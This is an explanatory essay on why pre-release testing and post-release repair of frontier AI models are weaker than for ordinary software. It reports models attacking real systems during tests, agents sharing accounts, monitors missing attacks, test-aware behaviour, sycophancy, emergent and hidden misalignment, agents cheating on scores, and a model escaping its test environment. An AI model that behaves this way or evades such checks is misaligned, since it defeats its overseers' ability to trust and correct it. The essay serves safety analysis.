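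All of this evidence comes from security tests, where models are assigned to attack something, so it doesn't show how often they behave like this in ordinary work. Another search suggests that serious cases are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, and found no other case as serious. The scan was automated, however, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

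### Failures that many copies share

Engineers sometimes guard against software faults by having several teams write the same program separately, then using the output that most versions produce. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked separately, all from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests.

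The versions were individually good. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on more than 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake without any contact. Several, for example, had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds the numbers. The experiment used students and a single problem, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere. Separate versions can still be useful, but nobody can simply multiply their failure rates together to get the chance that they fail at once.

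Different models probably have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In AISI's replay, six of the seven models, from two developers, frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also point to incidents with models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked more often than the two earlier OpenAI models tested. Switching to another developer's model may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

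When very many people use the same model, their errors are not independent. A thousand loan officers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. If they all rely on one model, an applicant whom it misjudges at one bank is likely to get the same answer at the next. Ordinary software has this problem too, as when 8.5 million computers crashed in July 2024, but those computers all failed at the same function. The same weights may write code for one customer and answer medical questions for another, so a tendency such as overstating results can appear in otherwise unrelated work. With one update, a provider can also change a model's behaviour in every application built on it, as Badagi and colleagues warn.

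Copies of an agent can also build on one another's misconduct, whereas two computers with the same bug fail in the same way but independently. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. AISI reports that later agents found and used those accounts.

Shared weaknesses matter most when one AI system checks another. Anthropic used an automated monitor to review its models' actions, and concluded that the monitor would probably not have flagged a similar incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code in July was a person and had no reason to believe that any of it was a simulation.

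## What tests before release can predict

Testers try some of the inputs a system will receive in use and infer how it will handle the rest. The same arithmetic limits how much they can infer from tests that find no failures, whether the system is a payroll program, an autopilot or a frontier model.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases. If testers pick n cases at random from real use, and no result affects another, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run becomes a one-in-twenty fluke when

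(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n cases without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is accurate enough once n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting operations without a single death. A surgeon with 100 such operations can claim only that the risk of death is probably below 3 per cent.

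For flight control, the limit is one failure in a billion hours. To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of flying day and night, or a thousand aircraft about 340 years.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations with a chatbot and finds no seriously harmful answer. The failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. If people hold a billion conversations a day with the chatbot, there could still be up to 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 300,000. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion test conversations without a failure. Users would hold that many in three days, but they would be exposed to any harmful answers.

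In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait about 114 years.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether testers could save time by repairing each fault as they found it and extrapolating the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Even assuming that such rapid improvement would continue, they estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years in the six programs they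 examined.

They found an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the target in about 16 months. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would be no faster than normal use.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a program runs without failing. An observer who starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to expect an even chance of a billion more, unless they had good reasons for confidence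 before the test began.

A developer's record is one possible reason to trust a new product, but it helps less than people might expect. If a company's method has succeeded on all n of its previous products, and there is no other evidence about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still one chance in twelve that the next product will fall short. The formula also assumes that the next product resembles the previous ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two programs were. The same problem arises when a developer's last ten AI models behaved well but the eleventh is much more capable.

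Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set any fixed limit on how low a failure rate could be shown. Some readers had taken these results to mean that nobody could ever show a rate below one in 10,000. Faster computers had made it feasible to run far more simulated tests, and the main doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was trustworthy and whether testers could tell a correct result from a wrong one.

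Developers of frontier models face those same doubts. They can run many test conversations at once, but they also have to judge every answer, and for large numbers they usually use another model to do it. If that model catches only half of the harmful answers, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it misses every failure of some kind, as Anthropic's monitor might have missed an attack like the one in July 2026, more tests provide no evidence about that kind of failure.

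### What engineers know besides the results

Engineers of ordinary software also know how the program works. Suppose a payroll program pays a higher rate for hours above 40. A programmer who has read the code knows that the same few lines handle 45 hours and 46, so a test of one is good evidence about the other. A programmer who hadn't read it would have much less reason to think so. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks the continuity of a bridge, which will carry a light lorry if it carries a heavy one. A program can work for inputs of 40 and 42 and fail for 41. This is one reason certifiers of flight software want to know which code the tests ran, as well as whether the program passed.

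Engineers can also reason about one part of a program at a time. They put the dangerous function in a small, separate subsystem, which needs the strongest evidence, and add a monitor that depends as little as possible on the rest. They can then require less of each part. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed a lower rate could not rely on one program alone.

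The most powerful method is proof, because a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they did not yet know of any such problem. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that the code of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines, meets its specification. A proof can still contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Boeing could in principle have proved that MCAS met its requirements, but this would not have prevented the crashes, because the requirements themselves were flawed.

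These methods explain how aviation authorities can accept software that nobody could test for long enough. Rushby and colleagues argue that most of the confidence comes from the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, which reviewers estimate from the code and the records of its development. Nobody has a comparable basis for saying that a frontier model is free of dangerous faults, so confidence in the model has to come from its failure rate. A model that fails seriously in one conversation in a million would fail about 1,000 times in a billion conversations, but a test of 10,000 conversations would have a 99 per cent chance of finding no serious failures.

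*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by what regulators know about causes. Regulators crash a car at about 50 kilometres an hour, and they know from physics that a slower crash will exert less force, so one test covers many collisions. They have no comparable way to know which requests a language model will treat alike.

Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In their imaginary test, every dangerous request contains the word "help" and no safe one does. A model could pass by refusing any request containing that word, then give bomb instructions to a child who asked without using it. Real models can also be sensitive to wording. Levy and Perl cite figures showing that leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 per cent of the time when testers slightly change the form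 of a harmful request.

Mathematical proof can't yet cover what tests miss. According to Levy and Perl, exact methods become impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons (the simple units that a network combines). Frontier models are vastly larger. Stanovsky and colleagues report that even a property that is easy to state precisely, such as "every sentence starts with a capital letter", is intractable to verify for a large language model over every possible input. For other properties, it is hard to say what anyone should prove, because nobody has a precise statement of "gives honest advice" or "does not pursue aims of its own".

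Stanovsky and colleagues go too far, however, when they conclude that it is impossible to know whether a test of any size indicates future behaviour. The rule of three works without a theory of causes, as long as the tests are a random sample of real use. Drug regulators likewise rely on trials even when they don't fully understand how a drug works. So for failures common enough to appear in a sample, the practical problem is getting a sample that resembles real use. Levy and Perl's proposal for statistical certification depends on solving this problem.

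### Use that differs from the tests

Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on where it is used. The same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody could calculate its reliability in one setting from tests in a different one. A general-purpose model is used in a much wider range of settings than an operating system was, and its developer can't list them all.

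Test conversations that a developer's staff write are not a random sample of what the public will type, and they may not be independent of each other. If a team generates 10,000 conversations from 50 templates, and the template largely determines whether the model fails, the team has in effect run 50 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03 per cent to 6 per cent.

A test can also contain clues that real use lacks. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) quotes a programmer who evolved small programs to classify images and got suspiciously good results within an hour. The programmer had stored the images in two databases, one slower than the other. The programs had learned to time how long each image took to arrive, so they would have been useless on images from anywhere else.

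OpenAI has tried to forecast how a new model will behave after release by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes the method. Researchers take past conversations between users and an earlier model, remove that model's reply, and have the new model answer instead. They then count how often the new model misbehaves and use the count to forecast its misbehavior after release.

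A summary of *Predicting LLM safety before release* reports how well replays predicted changes in GPT-5.4's misbehaviour after release. For the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time, so the difficult prompts were nearly useless for this purpose. These figures cover only the direction of the change, so a developer that knows a problem will grow may still not know whether it will double or increase tenfold.

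The method works least well for agents. An agent's next step depends on what its last one did to files, websites and other programs, so the researchers had to use another model to invent plausible results. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* acknowledges that the method also works only for behaviour that is common enough in current use. By the rule of three, testers would need to replay about three million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of something that happens once in a million. Past users were also mostly not attackers, and a request that ordinary people make once in ten million conversations can stop being rare once somebody discovers that it works and publishes it.

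Outside reviewers have the further handicap of knowing less than the developer about how people use its model, because user conversations are private. OpenAI says that the most informative evidence about models is often available only to the companies that built them. But its researchers found that replaying conversations from WildChat, a public collection that outsiders can use, was still informative.

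### Abilities that appear later

Past conversations also contain few requests that testers can replay to check a new model's added abilities, because people seldom ask a model for things they know it cannot do.

Researchers disagree about how predictable new abilities are. In 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance while models above a certain size did much better. They called these abilities "emergent" and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that the jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the answers.

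Suppose a task has a ten-digit answer and is scored as correct only if every digit is right. As models grow, their accuracy on each digit might rise steadily from 60 to 80 to 95 per cent. If errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers is the per-digit accuracy raised to the tenth power, which gives 0.6, 11 and 60 per cent. A researcher who measured single digits could have predicted the improvement, while one who measured only whole answers would have seen almost no progress before a sudden jump.

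This is a good reply about measurement, but it is less reassuring about danger. Breaking into a protected network also takes many steps, and an attacker who completes nine out of ten has usually failed to get in. Steady improvement at each step can therefore produce a sudden change in what the model can accomplish. Testers can predict this change by measuring the steps, but only if they have thought of the task and know its steps.

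Forecasts based on smaller models have had mixed results. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had accurately predicted how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. On another task, larger models had been doing steadily worse, but GPT-4 did better, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

A model's abilities can also grow after training ends. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems, and the score of an OpenAI model rose from about 18 per cent to about 79 per cent with no change to its weights. Search tools, programs that let a model run code, and more time to work on each task can have similar effects.

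When a test finds that a model cannot do something, the finding applies only to the instructions, tools and time used in the test. Users may get the model to do it within months of release, because they will have had more time to experiment than any tester had. Ordinary software has a weaker version of this problem. People find new uses for old programs, and attackers combine harmless features into harmful ones, but rephrasing the input to a payroll program does not enable it to write malicious code.

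### Systems that recognise the test

These problems all arise because tests cover too little. Tests can also mislead if the system can detect that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently with users, even if the test requests exactly match real ones.

Something can behave differently during a test without having any intelligence. Korzekwa describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, who studied simulated organisms that copied themselves and mutated. Ofria wanted to prevent mutations that made them copy faster, so he had the system test each mutant separately and delete the fast ones. Copying rates rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying while the test ran.

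Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) notes that researchers have observed it in a wide range of models, which occasionally change their behaviour as a result.

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they compared did worse in one kind of safety test than in comparable situations in real use. Both involved long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. One might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test, since, as Korzekwa argues, a model with aims its developers would reject has a reason to hide them from testers.

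Hsu and Arnesen then varied what the models were told. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and a false statement of the purpose pushed the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For instance, a model that misidentifies a test as a measure of persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in ordinary work.

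So awareness of being tested does not always make test results too favourable, and developers may sometimes be able to measure the gap and correct for it. But these results are about typical behaviour, and a model that deliberately concealed its aims might show no gap in any comparison its developer thought to make. A larger sample would not solve this, because the rule of three bounds the failure rate only under test conditions. If the model behaves differently elsewhere, even ten million clean results give no bound on failures there.

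### Volkswagen's test software

Ordinary software has been used to deceive testers too. From about 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a test stand. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

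Regulators had the legal power to refuse approval, but they approved these cars because they relied on laboratory tests that the cars could detect. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The power to refuse approval did matter later, after Volkswagen had offered other explanations for more than a year. The company admitted what it had done only when American regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

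The Volkswagen case shows that ordinary software can also behave differently under test. But people at Volkswagen and its suppliers had deliberately built that behaviour into the software, so other people could find it. Researchers later extracted the program from the engine computers and identified the instructions that compared the car's movements with those of the official test. Investigators could also look for the people responsible, who had left documents and could testify.

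A model learns to recognise tests during training, usually without anyone instructing it to. There is no separate block of instructions that an inspector could find and a programmer could delete. The developer may be as surprised as the regulator. Punishing fraud is a reasonable way to deter another case like Volkswagen's, but it does not prevent a difference in behaviour that no one intended or knew about.

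### Passing and failing

Testing could replace approval for ordinary programs only because people could read the code and users mostly did the same things every day. Developers of frontier models can rely much less on either, so clean test results are weaker evidence for a model than for an ordinary program.

A government certificate based on the same tests would have the same weakness, and could make the public more confident than the evidence justifies. Korzekwa concludes that evaluating a finished model is not enough on its own, partly for this reason and partly because a powerful model could do harm before release, while developers are still building and testing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes supplementing fixed sets of tests by monitoring models during training and use, and by having auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. But monitoring may be getting less dependable.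 AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible are weakening.

Tests are much better at finding danger than at ruling it out. A model can behave well in 10,000 test conversations and still be dangerous, but if it attacks a stranger's software project even once, that proves it can happen. A reviewer with the power to delay a release could act on that result even if they couldn't predict how often the model would do it in use. If the model passes, the reviewer needs another kind of evidence before calling it safe, just as regulators needed road tests to find out what Volkswagen's cars emitted in normal driving.

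## What can be repaired after release

A developer who cannot rule out dangerous faults before release may still be able to fix them afterwards. Ordinary software relies heavily on such fixes, and programmers have made them in much the same way for decades.

Suppose a payroll program underpays night staff when the clocks go back. Someone who works from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. that night works nine hours, but the program pays for eight. A nurse complains, and the hospital reports the error to the supplier. A programmer enters the nurse's shift and its date, gets the same wrong figure, and traces it to the line that subtracts the start time from the end time. The programmer changes that line to allow for the extra hour, adds the nurse's shift to the regression tests, and reruns them all. The supplier then publishes the patch, and each customer installs it.

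The test now passes, but the programmer has a better reason to trust the repair. Anyone who reads the new line can see that it will also work next year, and for a shift that starts at 11 p.m. Installation is usually the slowest step. Some owners of vulnerable Log4j copies still hadn't installed the fix after four years.

A developer can often reproduce a model's failure but can seldom find which weights caused it, so most repairs are made without finding them. The main options are below, with rough speeds for a hosted model (one that runs on computers the developer controls).

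| Repair | Speed | Side effects | How the developer knows it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the standing instructions | Hours | May alter unrelated answers, and users may find ways around them | Rerun the conversations that went wrong |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Hours for a simple rule, weeks for a trained filter | Blocks some harmless requests and adds cost | Count the attacks that get through and the harmless requests blocked |
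| Fine-tune | Hours to weeks | Can change behaviour that has nothing to do with the fault | Compare test results before and after, including on unrelated subjects |
| Retrain on different data | Weeks to months | Can remove useful abilities too | Compare with a model trained on the original data |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | Loses the update's improvements and brings back older faults | Look at the earlier version's record in use |
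| Withdraw the model | Hours | Users lose something they may depend on | Check that nobody can still reach it |

Filters can work well against a known danger. In 2025 Anthropic tested filters meant to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Of 10,000 attempts to get past the model's safety training, 86 per cent succeeded without the filters and 4.4 per cent with them. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computing needed by about 24 per cent. But when Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system, four people got through all eight stages of the challenge.

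Withdrawing a model is technically simple but can be commercially difficult. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users objected that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Four months earlier, OpenAI had repaired GPT-4o twice in two days. It had updated the model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, so it told people what they wanted to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

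The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI put the update through its usual checks before release. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was poor protection against sycophancy because it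 relied on user approval, much the same signal that had helped to cause the problem.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Hundreds of millions of people therefore had the faulty version for only a few days, and none of them had to install anything to remove it.

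On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a software outage, except that the bug was a personality. The comparison is fair, but unlike the payroll programmer, OpenAI reversed the update before looking for the cause, and its explanation was still provisional when it was published. OpenAI could reverse the update first because the fault was common and obvious and there was a better version to return to. A fault that appeared once in a million conversations, or that had been in every version, would have been much harder to notice and to reverse.

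OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy to its checks before release, as Hoare's programmers had done for bugs that customers found. It said it would let problems of this kind block a launch even if the figures looked good.

### Fine-tuning on one thing and changing another

A patch to the payroll program changes a line that deals with hours, while fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for everything. Fine-tuning may therefore also change behavior that the developer wanted to keep.

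In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Each came with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. When the researchers then asked about unrelated subjects, GPT-4o now sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although the new training data contained only code.

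After a change that was supposed to affect only the code it wrote, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out the difference in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The lower figure is the better guide to how often this happens, but it is still far too high.

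Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with requests that said it was for teaching. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither produced the effect, so the flawed code was not enough by itself. It seemed to matter that the answers made sense only if the assistant disregarded the user's interests or meant harm.

Later researchers have reproduced the effect, but not in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein found it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open-weight models, training each one twice. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned once. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families it covers, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models from China. If larger models are more susceptible,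 experiments on small models will understate the problem for frontier models.

The best-supported explanation of the cause comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found that a feature, or pattern of activity, that normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters had become more active. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

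Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character, including nasty ones, from the text it is first trained on. Fine-tuning on bad code could make a nasty character more prominent because such a character would be likely to write bad code. The model would then behave like that character on other subjects too. The researchers got similar results by training models on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. When someone needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

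Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the fine-tuning can partly predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out something already in the model.

Schreiber and Goldstein think misalignment from fine-tuning is avoidable. They saved copies of each model at intervals during fine-tuning and found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task. One model had acquired 93 per cent of the skill by step 8 of 40, with no measurable misalignment. Across the affected runs, stopping before misalignment appeared preserved an average of 93 per cent of the skill.

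That is useful advice for anyone about to fine-tune a model, but it has limits. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules, and none clearly reduced the wider misalignment without making the model learn the training examples less well. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of their models behaved about as badly when training was stopped early as it did after full training.

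### Repairs that hide the behaviour

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the misaligned GPT-4o, and this seemed very easy at first. Training the model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. A similar number of examples of correct health advice, unrelated to the original fault, reduced them to 0.5 per cent. Good behaviour, like bad behaviour, seems to spread from a narrow set of examples, so a developer may not need to find every fault in a model to reduce them all.

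But the repaired model trained on health advice was more likely than the other to go on writing insecure code. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on the original subject does more to reverse the damage, while training on another subject mainly suppresses its spread. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels even after longer retraining.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that such repairs might have hidden. They repeated the usual questions with added details that resembled the bad training data. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7 per cent of the time when they said they were bored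 on a fishing trip.

They found the same pattern with three proposed remedies.

- Diluting the bad data. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers told it to put its answer in the form of a piece of Python text, the rate rose to 25 per cent.
- Training on good data afterwards. After 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, a model fine-tuned on insecure code looked almost normal. With the Python instruction it still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, compared with none for the original GPT-4o.
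- Giving the bad behaviour an excuse during training. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. They tell the model in training that it is, for example, an evil assistant, so that it will associate the bad code with that instruction and behave normally without it. Models trained in this way did behave better by default, but some harmless instructions, such as one to be direct and honest, brought the misalignment back.

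Follow-up work also corrected one of the original findings. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code meant for teaching had looked safe, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the questions mentioned preparing a class.

The remedies still did some good. Retraining on 10,000 good examples left very little misalignment even with the cue, and a developer would be right to use it. But the developer would probably have run the ordinary tests and concluded that no misalignment was left. A regression test for the payroll program checks the calculation that was wrong, whereas a test of a repaired model checks only some of the situations in which the model used to misbehave. The researchers found the others only because they knew what had been in the bad training data.

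### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Another approach is to go back to the training data. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is the earlier Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training.

During that training, the model steadily improved at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot did not intend to teach this. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model practised for rewards. It removed both before publishing the weights and kept the general coding tasks.

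Moonshot then compared two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model supplied. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the version Moonshot released solved 81 per cent.

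Few developers have published a comparison like this, and it is better evidence than a single score because it isolates the effect of the data. The effect is modest. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it still solves four out of five tasks, whereas the older K3 solved only a third. People with general programming skill already have much of what it takes to write an exploit, and the same may be true of models. Moonshot would probably have had to remove a lot of useful coding ability to bring the score down to K3's level.

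Moonshot wanted to avoid putting the most advanced hacking ability into freely available models, but it did not claim to have made K3.1 Pro harmless. It argued that open models also help people who defend old software, and it said that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier notes that nobody outside the company can check that comparison, because the test is Moonshot's own.

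This repair also dealt with an ability, whereas emergent misalignment is a tendency. Removing security exercises makes a model worse at breaking into computers without making it less likely to try.

### Where models are easier to repair

In some ways, developers can repair models more easily than ordinary programs. Most importantly, they can replace a hosted model for every user at once. CrowdStrike's customers had to repair many of their crashed computers by hand, whereas OpenAI's users did not have to do anything.

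A developer can replace a model quickly when it hosts the model on its own computers. A company that runs an ordinary program on its own website can replace it just as quickly, and many now do. Still, most people use the leading closed models through the developer's computers, so slow installation is much less of a problem for these models than it was for Log4j.

Instant replacement can also deliver a bad update as fast as a good one, as happened with GPT-4o. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may finish its own tests and then find that the model has changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this undermines the usual assumption that an owner can freeze a system once its safety has been assured. Developers often let customers choose a model version by date, but they eventually withdraw old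 versions.

Finding a repair may also be getting easier. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes giving the job to AI agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, in small open-weight models. Working five at a time for up to 48 hours, they repeatedly read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and shared the result.

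Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests. For each test, they measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together before taking a root. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. Using the geometric mean stopped the agents from neglecting any test. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

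The agents reduced all ten failures. For each one, the best method also improved the model's result on another test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favors the agents, because only they could learn from each attempt, and because their winning method was the best of about 150 noisy results.

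In a smaller trial, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The early version then scored 65 per cent on a measure of alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the model that Anthropic released after its full training. The method needed only about 2,400 examples. This suggests that it can work on large models too, at least for the failures it is designed to fix.

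Several limits make this less reassuring than it sounds. In some of the runs on sycophancy, the agents closed less than a third of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive long further training on other tasks. The agents could work only on failures for which someone had a test, and developers are most likely to miss new or very rare failures. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Monitors caught these cases, and none affected the main results, but more sophisticated cheating might have gone undetected.

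The study makes it more likely that developers can fix a failure quickly after release once they can measure it. They still have the harder job of noticing the failure and building a good test for it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

All of these repairs assume that the developer still controls the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run them on their own computers without any connection to the developer. The developer can publish a better version, but it can't make anyone use it, and it can't see what the old copies are doing. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) mentions that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up the answers online. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, existing copies of K3 did not change, so they kept the tendencies that had led to this behavior.

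Before Moonshot published K3's weights, British and American government testers examined the model's ability to hack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model completely at that point, but not after publishing the weights.

Stolen or leaked weights have the same problem. In February 2023 Meta began giving its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. The developer's filters and standing instructions run separately from the weights, so a thief can run the model without them. Further training can also undo the safety training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples,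 for less than 20 cents.

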